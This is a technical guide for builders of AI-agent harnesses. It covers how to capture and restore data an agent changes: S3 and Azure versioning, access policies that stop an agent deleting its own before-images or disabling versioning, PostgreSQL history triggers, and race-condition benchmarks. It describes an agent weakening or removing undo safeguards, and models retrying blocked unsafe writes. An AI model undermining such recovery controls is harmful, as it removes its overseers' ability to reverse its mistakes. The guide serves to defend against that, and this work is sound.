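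Azure's billing can make old versions much cheaper, because it charges only once for blocks that several versions share. A program can upload a blob in blocks and later replace only some of them. If each of the 20 rewrites replaces 100 MB of the 5 GB object, the old versions add only 2 GB. But if the program uploads the whole blob each time, they add 100 GB, because Azure doesn't check whether new blocks match old ones. Moving a version to another storage tier also ends the saving for that version.

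### The cost of old versions

S3 stores each version as a complete object, even if only one byte changed. After 20 rewrites of a 5 GB object, the bucket holds the current object and 20 old versions. The old versions take up 100 GB. Standard storage in Amazon's US East regions costs $0.023 per GB a month for the first 50 TB, according to Enterprise Storage Forum, and that was still the list price in September 2026. At that price, the old versions cost $2.30 a month. If the object is exactly five billion bytes, they cost $2.14, because AWS bills in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than decimal ones.

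The cost grows if the session runs every day. An expiry rule, which S3 calls a lifecycle rule, can delete each old version a set number of days after a newer one replaced it:

| Old versions kept for | Storage they take up | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 700 GB | $16.10 |
| 30 days | 3 TB | $69 |
| No expiry, after one year | 36.5 TB | $839.50, and still rising |

AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning* warns that an expiry rule written before versioning was turned on no longer deletes data permanently by itself. The bucket's owner has to add a second rule for old versions (which AWS calls "noncurrent").

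Cheaper storage classes don't save money on versions kept for short periods. S3's infrequent-access class costs $0.0125 per GB a month, but AWS charges for at least 30 days. A version kept for 7 days would cost $0.0125 per GB there, compared with about $0.005 in standard storage.

### How a user can still lose the old state

Versioning is off by default in S3, and it can't recover anything overwritten before someone turned it on. Objects already in the bucket at that point get the version ID `null`, and S3 keeps them when a program next overwrites them. AWS recommends waiting 15 minutes after first turning versioning on before writing or deleting objects. A harness therefore can't rely on turning it on just before the agent's first write. The harness should check the setting when the session starts and block writes to the bucket if versioning is off.

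An expiry rule can delete the old version before anyone notices the mistake. If a company opens a report only at the end of each month, a 7-day rule may leave nothing to restore. A rule that keeps only the ten most recent old versions is riskier with agents, because 20 rewrites in one session can make the version from before the session eligible for deletion. A retention period in days is safer, but should be longer than users normally take to find an error.

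If an agent changes an S3 object's tags or access permissions, S3 alters the existing version instead of creating a new one, and keeps no record of the old values. Losing the old tags matters because a company can use tags to control who may read an object. Copying an old version back also doesn't restore its access control list, the permissions attached to that object. The harness has to read and save tags and permissions before changing them, but they take up little space.

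S3 keeps a separate version history for each object, so a bucket has no single version number that could serve as a common restore point. In an example on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, a user renames a directory of 500 files on a file system linked to a bucket. In S3, this creates 500 new objects and puts delete markers on the 500 old ones. A tool reverses the change with two batch jobs, one to put delete markers on the new objects and one to remove the markers from the old ones. If the change had also overwritten existing objects, a third job would have to restore those. A program that reads the bucket while the jobs are running can find some files restored and others not.

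Azure can restore all the blobs in a container to their state at a chosen time, according to the study guide Learn in Practice. This requires versioning, a log of changes called the change feed, and soft delete, which keeps deleted data for a set period. But the restore also undoes other people's later changes. If the harness has saved the version IDs for each write, it can restore only the objects the agent changed.

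### Keeping old versions safe from the agent

An agent whose credentials allow it to delete versions can destroy its own before-images. In S3, this takes a separate permission, `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`. An agent can read, upload and plainly delete objects without it. For a bucket called `reports`, the following statement in the agent's access policy denies that permission and two others:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
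  "Action": [
    "s3:DeleteObjectVersion",
    "s3:PutBucketVersioning",
    "s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration"
  ],
  "Resource": ["arn:aws:s3:::reports", "arn:aws:s3:::reports/*"]
}
```

The last two permissions matter because an agent could lose the old versions without deleting any itself, by suspending versioning or setting a one-day expiry rule. The agent must also not be able to edit its own permissions policy.

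According to AWS, removing a delete marker requires the same permission as destroying a version. An agent given that permission to undo its own deletions could also destroy the saved data, so restores should run under separate credentials that only the harness or an administrator can use. The harness can restore a deleted object without the permission by copying an old version back.

Azure also separates these rights. The standard role for writing data can delete the current version of a blob, but only a higher role can delete previous versions. Microsoft notes that one identity can hold both roles, so a reviewer should check which ones the agent has. Google Cloud recommends soft delete to protect against accidental or malicious deletion. If an agent deletes an old version by its generation number, soft delete keeps it for a further period. Unlike versioning, soft delete can help when someone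 deletes a whole bucket.

S3's Object Lock can protect old versions from an administrator's mistake, which separate credentials don't do. It blocks the deletion of a version until a set date and works only in buckets with versioning. According to AWS, a lock applies to one version and doesn't prevent new versions or delete markers. The agent can therefore keep changing the object while its earlier versions are locked.

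AWS describes two kinds of lock with an end date. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can still delete the version or change the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the version before the period ends. S3 also offers a legal hold, which lasts until someone removes it.

A compliance lock is risky for routine agent work. With daily sessions and a 30-day lock on every version, the company must keep paying about $69 a month for old versions, even if it no longer wants them. It also can't erase a customer's data from a locked version when the customer asks. Governance mode avoids both problems if only an administrator can override it. MFA delete is a milder safeguard that requires a second form of authentication to permanently delete a version or change the bucket's versioning setting.

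### History tables: restoring one row

A history table stores the old contents of a row each time someone changes or deletes it. SQL Server and MariaDB can keep such a history automatically. In PostgreSQL 18, a trigger (a function that the database runs on each change) can do the same for the shared `customers` table:

```
CREATE TABLE public.customers_history (LIKE public.customers);
ALTER TABLE public.customers_history
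  ADD replaced_at timestamptz DEFAULT clock_timestamp(),
  ADD replaced_by text DEFAULT session_user;

CREATE FUNCTION keep_old_row() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER AS $$
BEGIN
  INSERT INTO public.customers_history SELECT OLD.*;
  RETURN NULL;
END $$;

CREATE TRIGGER keep_old_row
AFTER UPDATE OR DELETE ON public.customers
FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION keep_old_row();
```

The copy is part of the same transaction as the change. `SECURITY DEFINER` makes the function run with its owner's permissions, so the agent needs no access to the history table and can't erase its contents. The agent should also have its own database login, so that `replaced_by` distinguishes its changes from colleagues' changes.

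This method restores individual rows without affecting others, but restoring a whole row can undo later edits to it. Suppose the agent sets a customer's status to "closed" and a colleague then corrects the phone number. Restoring the old row would also bring back the wrong phone number. The harness should restore only the `status` column, and only if it still contains the agent's value.

The trigger also captures changes from scripts and other programs, which a harness that saves rows itself would miss. But it doesn't run when someone empties the table with `TRUNCATE` or removes it with `DROP TABLE`, so the agent shouldn't have permission for either. The history grows with every change anyone makes, so the company has to decide when to delete old entries.

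### Point-in-time recovery: restoring a whole database

Point-in-time recovery combines an occasional full backup with a continuous log of later changes. To recover, the database restores the backup and replays the log up to a chosen moment. PostgreSQL also lets a harness put a named marker in the log before a risky write:

```
SELECT pg_create_restore_point('before-17');
```

The marker takes almost no space or time, but it is useful only if the server already archives its log and has an earlier backup. The harness's database account also needs permission to create the marker.

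Point-in-time recovery in PostgreSQL rebuilds every database on the server. If an agent makes a mistake at 10:00 and, at 11:00, someone restores the server to its state at 9:59, all the orders customers placed in that hour are lost too. Administrators usually avoid this by recovering to a second server and copying the earlier versions of the damaged rows or tables back to the live database. This preserves other people's work, except where it changed the same data.

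Recovery can also be slow. Restoring a 200 GB backup at 500 MB/s takes 400 s, and replaying the log adds to that. A full restore is a lot of work to recover one row, but it may be the only option if the agent dropped a table that had no other copy.

### Branches: working on a separate copy

A database branch starts with the data of another branch and then changes independently. *Planarian*'s proxy normally saves old rows before each change, but it could use a database's own branches instead. *Planarian* gives Neon and Dolt as examples of databases with branches.

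Neon is a hosted PostgreSQL service. A new Neon branch shares its unchanged data with the original, much as a copy-on-write clone does. The agent can work on a branch while colleagues continue on the main one. If the agent makes a mistake, the user can delete its branch without affecting anyone else's work.

If the agent's work is correct, someone still has to apply it to the main branch, for example by running the same statements there. The main branch may have changed in the meantime, so the statements can affect different rows.

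Neon can also start a branch from a past moment within the history it keeps. The harness can then read a lost row from that branch and write it back to the main branch. Resetting the main branch to that moment would undo everyone's later changes.

Dolt is a database with MySQL-style SQL and version control modelled on Git. It can show an old row, compare two versions of a table, or return a whole branch to an earlier commit. If an agent changes a customer's status on its own branch and a colleague changes the same customer's phone number on the main branch, Dolt can merge the branches and keep both changes. If they set the status to different values, Dolt reports a conflict for someone to resolve.

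Dolt can also reverse one commit and keep the later ones, provided they don't conflict with the reversal. By default, a SQL `COMMIT` doesn't create a Dolt commit, so the harness has to create one before and after the agent's work. It should do this on a branch that only the agent uses, because a Dolt commit on a shared branch can include changes that colleagues made at the same time, and reversing that commit would remove them too.

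## Preventing other changes from making the captured state wrong

Bucket versioning and history tables keep exactly what each write replaced. With most other captures, the harness copies the old state and the agent writes a moment later. If someone changes the data in between, the copy is stale. A harness can prevent this with a lock, a conditional write or a capture that is part of the write itself. It needs a separate check for changes made after the agent's write, when it restores the old state.

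### How an undo erases a colleague's work

Suppose the shared PostgreSQL row in the example session contains a customer's credit limit:

| Time | Event | Credit limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The harness saves the row | 500 (A) |
| 10:00:12 | A colleague raises the limit | 800 (B) |
| 10:00:30 | The agent writes to the row | 1,000 (C) |
| 11:00:00 | The user undoes the agent's write | 500 (A) |

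A colleague changed the row's value to 800, and the agent then overwrote it with a value chosen before that change. This is called a lost update. Undoing the agent's write should have restored 800, but the harness had saved the row before the colleague's change.

### How likely the race is

If outside changes arrive at random, the chance that at least one arrives between the capture and the write is:

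```
chance per write = 1 − e^(−λΔ)
```

If outside changes occur at an average rate of λ per second and the gap between capturing a before-image and writing is Δ seconds, the chance of at least one stale before-image over 60 writes is 1 − e^(−60λΔ). For six changes an hour, λ is 1/600.

| Gap | Chance per write | Chance over 60 writes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 4.9% | 95% |
| 5 s | 0.8% | 39% |
| 50 ms | 0.008% | 0.5% |

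If a harness avoids a second read by saving the row as the model first read it, there is a long gap between the read and the write, because the model has to generate its response and a person may have to approve the write. Reading the row again just before the write shortens the gap to around 50 ms. That is a large improvement, but a company running 1,000 such sessions a day would still have about five with a stale before-image.

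The formula assumes that changes arrive independently at a steady rate, and that the gaps are equally long and don't overlap. The figures for 60 writes also assume that every write goes to data other people change this often. In the example session, only the PostgreSQL row is shared. If it receives seven of the 60 writes, the risk with a 30 s gap is about 30%.

Real changes tend to come in clusters. Six changes an hour is 144 a day, and if they all fall within eight working hours, the rate in that period is 18 an hour. With a 30 s gap, each write the agent makes in that period has a 14% chance of a race. The risk is higher still if the agent and a colleague are both responding to the same customer's complaint. A builder can estimate λ from a history table by counting the changes that the agent didn't make, including those made by scheduled jobs and other agents.

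Security researchers call this kind of race "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU). Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, introduced TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that need at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks had a possible race, because a later call relied on something an earlier call had read.

In the messaging tasks, the average gap between two such calls was 1.70 s. Merging the two tools into one eliminated the model's response between the calls and cut the gap to 0.07 s. At six outside changes an hour, that would reduce the chance of a race from about 0.28% to 0.01% per pair of calls. A merged tool still leaves a gap unless it also locks the data.

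Finding the risky pairs automatically was harder. A detector that relied on tool descriptions caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. The share of executed runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8% when merged tools, the detector and rewritten prompts were combined. The benchmark counts opportunities for a race, so it doesn't measure how often one would do damage.

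### Files that change while the harness copies them

Another program can also change the database during the capture. Copying the 2 GB database takes 4 s and runs from the start of the file to the end. If another program updates an index near the start and a record near the end, after the index is copied but before the record is, the copy contains the old index and the new record. That combination never existed on disk, so restoring it can leave a file that no program can read. At six changes an hour, the chance of a change during one copy is about 0.7%, or 12% over 20 copies.

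A filesystem snapshot avoids the problem of a file changing while it is being copied, as does a reflink made while SQLite's write lock is held. Without either, the harness can compare the file's size and modification time before and after the copy, and start again if they differ. This check can miss a change, and it fails with a file that changes constantly, such as a busy log. For such a file, the harness has to pause the program writing to it or use that program's backup command.

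For a small file on Linux, the harness can make the capture part of the write. It puts the agent's new version in a temporary file and then swaps the two names:

```
mv --exchange config.new config.ini
```

The swap is a single step. Afterward, `config.new` contains the file that the agent's version replaced, including any change a colleague saved just before the swap. If the hash of `config.new` differs from that of the file the agent read, the harness should report a conflict.

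The option needs a recent version of `mv` and both files on the same filesystem. The harness should flush the new version to disk before the swap and give it the old file's permissions. A program that already has the old file open can still write to it, which would alter the before-image, so the harness should make a separate copy if possible.

### Why one transaction may not be enough

Putting the read and the write in one PostgreSQL transaction looks like a solution:

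```
BEGIN;
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = 7;     -- limit is 500
-- a colleague sets the limit to 800 and commits
UPDATE customers SET credit_limit = 1000 WHERE id = 7;
COMMIT;
```

The before-image is still stale. PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* explains that at the default level, READ COMMITTED, each statement works from a new view of the committed data. The `SELECT` returned 500, but the `UPDATE` changed the newest version of the row, which contained 800. If the colleague's transaction had still been open, the `UPDATE` would have waited for it to finish and then replaced 800.

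Adding `FOR UPDATE` to the `SELECT` locks the row, so nobody else can change it until the transaction ends. If a colleague is already changing the row, the `SELECT` waits and then returns the updated version, so the harness saves 800.

The other option is a stricter isolation level. At REPEATABLE READ, the whole transaction works from one snapshot of the data. If the `UPDATE` reaches a row that another transaction has changed since the snapshot, PostgreSQL cancels the transaction with an error, and the harness has to repeat the whole transaction, including the capture. SERIALIZABLE also detects conflicts involving data that a transaction has only read, but REPEATABLE READ is enough to keep the before-image of one row accurate.

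A statement that changes several rows can also change rows the harness hasn't saved. Suppose the harness saves and locks the 40 orders marked "late", and then runs an `UPDATE` on every late order. If a scheduled job marks another order as late between the two statements, the `UPDATE` changes 41 orders, but the harness has only 40 before-images. The locks don't prevent this because they cover only the rows the first statement returned. The harness can limit the `UPDATE` to the saved row IDs, or use REPEATABLE READ, which excludes the new late order from both statements.

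### What a lock costs other people

Colleagues can still read a locked row, but according to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, anyone who tries to change it waits indefinitely for the lock unless there is a deadlock. The harness should therefore take the lock after the model has finished its response and any approval has been given. If it held the lock while waiting an hour for approval, nobody else could change that customer's record during that time. A timeout on idle transactions (`idle_in_transaction_session_timeout`) releases the row if the harness stalls.

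Deadlocks become more likely with several agents. If one agent locks customer 7 and then needs customer 9, while another has locked customer 9 and needs customer 7, neither can continue. PostgreSQL detects this and cancels one of the transactions, but it is hard to predict which. Locking rows in a fixed order, such as by ID, prevents this kind of deadlock.

PostgreSQL also offers advisory locks, whose meaning the application defines. A harness can hold one across several transactions without blocking the row. Two agents using the same harness could take turns this way, but a colleague's admin page that doesn't request the lock can change the row at any time. File locks on Linux generally have the same weakness.

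### Writing only if nothing has changed

With a conditional write, nobody has to wait. The harness saves the record along with its version token and sends the token back with the write. On the web, the token is an ETag and the condition goes in an `If-Match` header:

```
PATCH /customers/7
If-Match: "17"

{"credit_limit": 1000}
```

The server makes the change only if the record is still at version 17. Otherwise it refuses with status 412. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014), a since-replaced edition of the web standard, gives preventing lost updates as a reason for attaching such conditions to writes.

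The condition also ensures that the before-image is correct whenever the server accepts the write, because the write can then only have replaced version 17, the version the harness saved. The harness can therefore keep the copy from the model's original read and skip the second read, even if the write comes 30 s later.

This works only if the service supports the `If-Match` header, because a service that ignores it will carry out the write regardless. Some organizations make the condition compulsory. GIG Cymru's *Concurrency control*, part of a Welsh health service API standard, calls for servers to return status 428 and reject the write if the header is missing.

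Resending a refused request with the same token fails every time. http.dev's *If-Match* describes the correct sequence as fetching the record again, applying the change to the current state and sending it with the new token. An agent's harness also has to save the refetched record as the new before-image. When the agent is creating a record, `If-None-Match: *` makes the server refuse the write if the record already exists.

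PostgreSQL can do the same with a version column:

```
UPDATE customers SET credit_limit = 1000, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 7 AND version = 17;
```

If the statement changes no rows, the version number didn't match or the row no longer exists. This check is safe at READ COMMITTED because, after waiting for another writer, PostgreSQL checks the condition again on the newest version of the row. But it works only if every program increments the version number with every change, so a trigger should increment it.

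### Choosing between the remedies

The last remedy is to capture inside the write, as when PostgreSQL returns the old row from an `UPDATE`. In the credit-limit example, the remedies lead to different results:

| Remedy | What happens to the colleague's 800 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A second read just before the write | The harness usually saves it, but can miss a change in the last 50 ms | One more read |
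| A row lock around the read and write | The harness saves it, and the agent then overwrites it | Other writers wait |
| A version token from the model's read | The server refuses the agent's write, so 800 stays | Retries, even after harmless changes |
| Capture inside the write | The agent overwrites it, but an undo restores it | Few services return old values |

A short lock and a capture inside the write both produce an accurate before-image, but neither checks whether the agent's decision still makes sense. If the model chose 1,000 in order to double a limit of 500, it might have chosen differently had it seen 800. Only the version token detects any change made since the model read the row, but it also stops the agent when the colleague's change has nothing to do with the decision.

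### ShiftGuard: how often a check blocks the wrong write

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback. The paper's system, ShiftGuard, covers sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role. It pairs changes that make an operation unsafe with changes that don't.

In one example, an agent has read that a dataset passed validation and plans to promote it, meaning to mark it as the official version. Before the agent writes, another change raises the record from version 17 to 18. That change is either harmful (the validation result becomes "failed") or harmless (only an audit field changes). A version check blocks the promotion in both cases. A condition check blocks it only in the harmful case, because the write succeeds only if the facts that matter still hold: the validation passed, policy allows the promotion, and nobody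 has promoted the dataset yet.

The operations ran on a real PostgreSQL database. In the main test, a second program made its change between an operation's check and its write. Each kind of check went through 3,520 scripted decisions, of which 1,600 had a harmful race, 1,600 had a harmless one and 320 had none.

| Check | Unsafe writes, out of all decisions | Harmless races blocked | Median time |
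|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| A separate check before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Version recorded by the harness | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition inside the write | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Row lock (`FOR UPDATE`) | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |
| SERIALIZABLE transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |

The 45.5% is the 1,600 harmful races as a share of 3,520, so it doesn't estimate how often races happen in practice. All 1,600 got through, which shows that a separate check gives no protection against a change that arrives just after it. In other tests, where changes arrived at random times, a separate check let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes, because the gap between the check and the write was so short.

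The version check's 80% rate of needless blocks also depends on the mix of cases, because it blocked the write in all 1,280 harmless races that changed the row and in none of the 320 that changed only a separate table. In the timed tests, with sixteen programs making changes and 0.3 s between the agent's read and write, needless blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. A version check therefore causes few needless blocks on a record that rarely changes, but many on one that other programs keep updating with timestamps or counters.

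All the checks had median times under a millisecond, negligible compared with several seconds of inference. The version check looks fastest partly because a refused write finishes sooner. In trials without a race, the version check took 0.17 ms and the condition check took 0.20 ms. The database ran locally, so a remote one would add network time, and a lock or SERIALIZABLE transaction with separate reads and writes would need more round trips.

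### Who should hold the version token

ShiftGuard also compared taking the version number from the harness's record of the read with taking it from the model's tool call. It replayed 3,456 tool calls from three small open models against the same races. No unsafe write got through when the number came from the harness, but 4.9% of the decisions led to one when it came from the model.

The cause was copying errors. A model that had read version 17 sometimes wrote 18, and if a harmful change had just raised the version to 18, the check passed. Phi-4-mini gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its tool calls and had an unsafe-write rate of 14.7%. The Qwen and Gemma models, including two larger ones in a separate run, copied more reliably and had unsafe-write rates of at most 1.1%. More capable models may make even fewer mistakes, but the harness already has the number from the read, so there is no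 reason to get it from the model.

The explanation a model receives after a block also affects whether it retries. In a test where every retry would have been unsafe, the models retried after 48.2% of blocks when they received only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried after 1.6% when they received the current record and the specific condition that had failed. A harness should return the current record and the failed condition, and check any retry as strictly as the first attempt.

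### What condition checks can miss

A condition check catches only the hazards its list of conditions covers. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the lists didn't cover, and the condition check missed all five in every trial. The version check stopped the three that changed the row's version but missed the two in other tables: a new reference to an item the agent was about to delete, and a quota that had run out.

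Adding the missing condition wasn't always enough. Extending the delete statement to check the other table for references stopped the deletion when the reference was already committed. When another program was still adding the reference, the deletion waited for that program but then used its earlier view of the other table, and went ahead in all 100 trials. To fix this, both programs locked the item's row first, and the deletion checked for references in a new statement after getting the lock. That version allowed no unsafe deletions, and the median time rose from 2.10 ms to 2.31 ms.

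These are controlled tests with a fixed set of operations, and the same team developed the checks and the program that scored them. The tests provide strong evidence of how each mechanism behaves in a given race, but little evidence of how often an agent would encounter a race in ordinary use.

### A safe write with a stale before-image

ShiftGuard tested whether writes were safe and didn't test before-images, but its design suggests that a before-image can be stale even when the condition check passes. Suppose the harness saves the dataset's record at version 17, a colleague updates the audit field, and the agent's promotion goes through because the conditions still hold. The saved record contains the old audit value, so restoring the whole record would erase the colleague's update. The same would apply to all 1,280 harmless races that changed the row, if the harness had saved each row when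 the agent read it.

The version check avoids this by refusing the write. To keep the condition check's advantage, the harness can save the old row in the same statement, as in the earlier PostgreSQL example that copies it to `before_images`. For the credit limit, where the safety condition is that the account is still open, only the update inside that statement changes:

```
UPDATE customers SET credit_limit = 1000
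WHERE id = 7 AND account_status = 'open'
RETURNING old.*
```

If a colleague has just changed the phone number, the write still succeeds and the before-image contains the number the colleague entered. If someone has closed the account, the statement doesn't change any data or save a before-image.

### Changes made after the agent's write

Restoring an accurate before-image can still erase later work, so the harness should first compare the current state with the after-image. If they differ but the current state matches the before-image, someone has already reversed the change by hand and there is nothing left to do. If someone has changed a different part, the harness can restore only what the agent changed. If someone has changed the same part, the harness should show the user the old value, the agent's value and the current one, and ask which to keep. If no one is available to answer, it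 should stop and leave the current value in place.

A merge can finish without a conflict and still produce a wrong record. If the agent changed a customer's country and a colleague then corrected the postcode to match, restoring only the country leaves an address that doesn't exist. The harness should ask before merging unless the fields are independent.

A conditional write guards against another change between the comparison and the restore. To restore a limit of 800 that the agent changed to 1,000:

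```
UPDATE customers SET credit_limit = 800
WHERE id = 7 AND credit_limit = 1000;
```

The check can also miss a change made between two of the agent's own writes. Suppose the agent sets the limit to 900, a colleague changes it to 950, and the agent then sets it to 1,000. The current value matches the agent's last after-image, so the check passes, and a harness that saved the row only at the start of the session would restore that early value and lose the colleague's 950. A harness that saves a before-image for each write can detect the colleague's change by comparing each before-image with the previous write's after-image. Here the second before-image is 950 and the first after-image is 900, so an undo of the whole session should stop at 950 and ask before going further.

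### How Hermes protects hand edits

Hermes applies a simple form of this rule to files. According to Nous Research, when one of its two editing tools, `write_file` and `patch`, writes a file, Hermes records a hash of the result as an after-image. During a rollback, it restores a file only if the file's current hash matches the recorded one. It skips the others and lists them as hand edits it kept. The user can preview the differences first, and can add `--all` to overwrite the hand edits too. Hermes also snapshots the current files before restoring anything, so the user can reverse the rollback.

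The rule works on whole files, so if someone corrects a single comma in a file, all of the agent's changes to that file stay. This is safer than overwriting the correction, but it can leave the project with some files restored and others not. The user can find the unrestored files in the list of skipped files.

Hermes records hashes only for edits made with the two editing tools. If the agent changes `config.py` with `sed`, Hermes takes a snapshot first, but the file's new hash doesn't match any recorded one. By the documented rule, a default rollback would then keep the agent's change and list it as the user's. Using `--all` would restore the file, but it would also restore every file the user edited by hand.

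If Hermes has no recorded hashes for a project, it falls back to a full restore. The user's own edits are therefore unprotected when the agent has worked in the project only through shell commands. A harness could reduce both problems by hashing the files that changed during each shell command, but it would need a way to exclude edits the user made while the command was running.

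## Handling remote services that reveal too little state

Locks and version tokens keep a before-image accurate only if the harness can read the old data. Many hosted services return only part of a record, and a partial reply can look exactly like a complete one. If the harness saves a partial reply before the agent writes, no one notices the missing data until a restore fails.

### Reads that succeed but leave something out

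A read can return without an error and still be useless for a restore. This can happen for several reasons:

- Services that store passwords and keys often accept a new value but never return the old one.
- An agent's account may have permission to change a field but not to view it. Some services simply leave such fields out of the reply.
- Long lists arrive in pages, and a list view may cut off long text.
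- Large services keep several copies of their data, called replicas, and some lag behind. If the agent writes twice in quick succession, the read before the second write may return the state from before the first. Undoing the second write would then undo both.
- The server assigns some values itself, such as record identifiers and creation dates. The harness can read them but usually can't write them back.
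- Deleting a customer may also delete that customer's orders and notes, which a read of the customer record doesn't include.

The harness can detect some of these problems automatically. It can compare the number of items it received with the total the service reports to find missing items, and compare each read with the after-image of the agent's previous write to detect a lagging replica. The reply may not show that values are unreadable or fields are hidden, so a builder has to find those problems by testing.

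### An overwritten secret on GitHub

GitHub hosts code and runs automated jobs, called workflows, through a service named GitHub Actions. Projects can store passwords and access tokens there as secrets. In the 2026-03-10 version of the interface that GitHub documents, reading a secret returns a name and two dates:

```
GET /repos/acme/shop/actions/secrets/DEPLOY_TOKEN

{
  "name": "DEPLOY_TOKEN",
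  "created_at": "2026-01-10T14:59:22Z",
  "updated_at": "2026-08-02T09:12:40Z"
}
```

A `PUT` request to the same address replaces the value, and none of the documented operations returns the old one. If the hosted secret in the example session is `DEPLOY_TOKEN`, the user can recover the old token only from a copy kept elsewhere. A workflow can use the secret while it runs, so someone could write one that sends the value to the harness before the agent's write. But an attacker could steal the secret the same way, so a builder shouldn't make this routine.

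The rest of the reply is still useful. If the secret doesn't exist before the write, the harness can undo the write by deleting the secret. If `updated_at` has changed since the agent's write, someone else has replaced the secret, and the harness should ask before restoring anything. The documented update request can't be made conditional on that date, so the harness can miss a change made after it checks.

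The harness can also save the agent's own writes. GitHub requires the sender to encrypt each new value with a public key, and the harness can keep the encrypted text even though it can't read it. Sending the same text again should restore that value, as long as GitHub still accepts the key. If six of the session's 60 writes go to this secret, the harness can restore any of the first five values. It still can't restore the value from before the session, which is probably the one the user wants.

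An organization secret's visibility setting can limit it to selected repositories, but the list of those repositories has a separate address. GitHub returns 30 entries per page by default and at most 100. If 45 repositories use the secret and the harness saves only the first 30, restoring that list removes the secret from the other 15, because the request replaces the whole list. The harness can detect the missing entries by comparing the number it saved with the `total_count` in the reply.

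The request that changes a secret's visibility also requires a value, so an agent that uses it only to give more repositories access has to overwrite the secret too.

### A deleted record that returns under a new identifier

Suppose an agent deletes customer 7 from a hosted customer database after the harness has saved every field. The harness recreates the customer, but the service assigns the new record the number 8121. The customer's page looks right, but any surviving orders, links in emails and other companies' systems still refer to customer 7. The new record also has today's creation date, so the customer may appear in a report of new sign-ups or receive a welcome message.

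The harness can repair the links it knows about by changing the customer number in each order from 7 to 8121. If the service deleted the orders too, the harness has to recreate them from its own copies after it recreates the customer, and they may also get new numbers. The harness can't repair links outside the service.

The harness should also note that record 7 is now record 8121, because earlier before-images still use the old ID. If the agent changed the customer's phone number before deleting the record, undoing both steps means recreating the customer and then sending the old phone number to record 8121, since a request to record 7 would fail.

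### Testing whether a restore works

A builder can find most of these problems by writing a service's own reply back to it. The test needs a disposable record, preferably in a test account, because the changes may send real notifications:

1. Create a record with a distinctive value in every field. Link more records to it than fit on one page.
2. Read the record and everything linked to it, and save the replies.
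3. Change every field the agent might change.
4. Write the first reading back.
5. Read everything again, wait a minute for any lagging replicas, and read it once more.
6. Compare every field and linked record with the first reading.
7. Delete the record, restore it and compare again.
8. Repeat the test with the agent's own permissions for the reads and writes, but use an administrator's account for the comparison.

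For a service that exchanges records as JSON, steps 2 to 6 might look like this for a single record:

```
A="Authorization: Bearer $TOKEN"
J="Content-Type: application/json"
URL="https://api.example.com/customers/$ID"

curl -fsS -H "$A" "$URL" | jq -S . > first.json
curl -fsS -H "$A" -H "$J" -X PATCH -d '{"status":"closed"}' "$URL"
curl -fsS -H "$A" -H "$J" -X PUT -d @first.json "$URL"
sleep 60
curl -fsS -H "$A" "$URL" | jq -S . > second.json
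diff first.json second.json
```

If the service rejects the `PUT` because the reading contains an identifier or a date, the tester should remove the fields the server assigns and try again. A later `updated_at` is normal after a successful `PUT`.

Step 8 matters because a `PUT` often replaces the whole record. If the agent's account can't view the `credit_limit` field, its reading omits that field, and writing the reading back may reset the limit to zero. The agent's two readings still match because neither contains the field, so only the administrator can see the damage. If restores run under separate credentials, the tester should also try writing the agent's reading back with those credentials.

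No account can compare a restored secret with the original, so the tester has to test the secret by using it, for example to log in.

A disposable record may lack the automated rules and connections to other systems that a real customer record has, so the tester should also check the service's activity log for messages or jobs that the changes triggered. The test is worth repeating when a new version of the service's interface comes out, because the service may have changed.

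The result puts each operation in one of three classes:

- **Restorable:** every field and link returns, apart from values such as `updated_at` that nothing else depends on.
- **Partly restorable:** the main data return, but the tester can list fields or links that don't.
- **Not restorable:** the harness can't read or recreate the data the user would want back.

A single service can have operations in all three classes. With GitHub's secrets, the documented behaviour suggests these results:

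| Operation | What a restore can do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Create a secret | Delete it | Restorable |
| Change the list of selected repositories | Send the complete old list | Restorable |
| Change an organization secret's visibility and value | Restore the access settings, but not the old value | Partly restorable |
| Replace or delete a secret | Nothing without another copy | Not restorable |

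The harness should store the class next to each tool and treat any operation nobody has tested as not restorable.

### What the Model Context Protocol lets a server declare

A builder might hope that the service itself would supply this classification. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does let a server attach hints to each tool. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post from March lists four hints about a tool's behaviour, each either true or false:

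| Hint | What it declares | If the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | Assume it changes something |
| `destructiveHint` | Changes may be destructive, as opposed to only adding something | Assume they may be |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | Assume it isn't |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | Assume it does |

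None of the four hints indicates whether a change is reversible. Overwriting a row is destructive, but a history table makes the old values easy to restore. Sending an email only adds a message, so a server could mark the action as non-destructive even though nobody can recall the email. A harness that skips approval whenever `destructiveHint` is false would send the email without asking.

The caution about trusting read-only labels applies to all four hints, according to *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page in Model Context Protocol's C# documentation. Many servers provide no hints at all, according to the blog post.

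The current Model Context Protocol specification went live on July 28, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The project's summary of the release mentions changes such as those to caching and authorization, but no snapshot or undo operation. A server can still offer its own undo as an ordinary tool.

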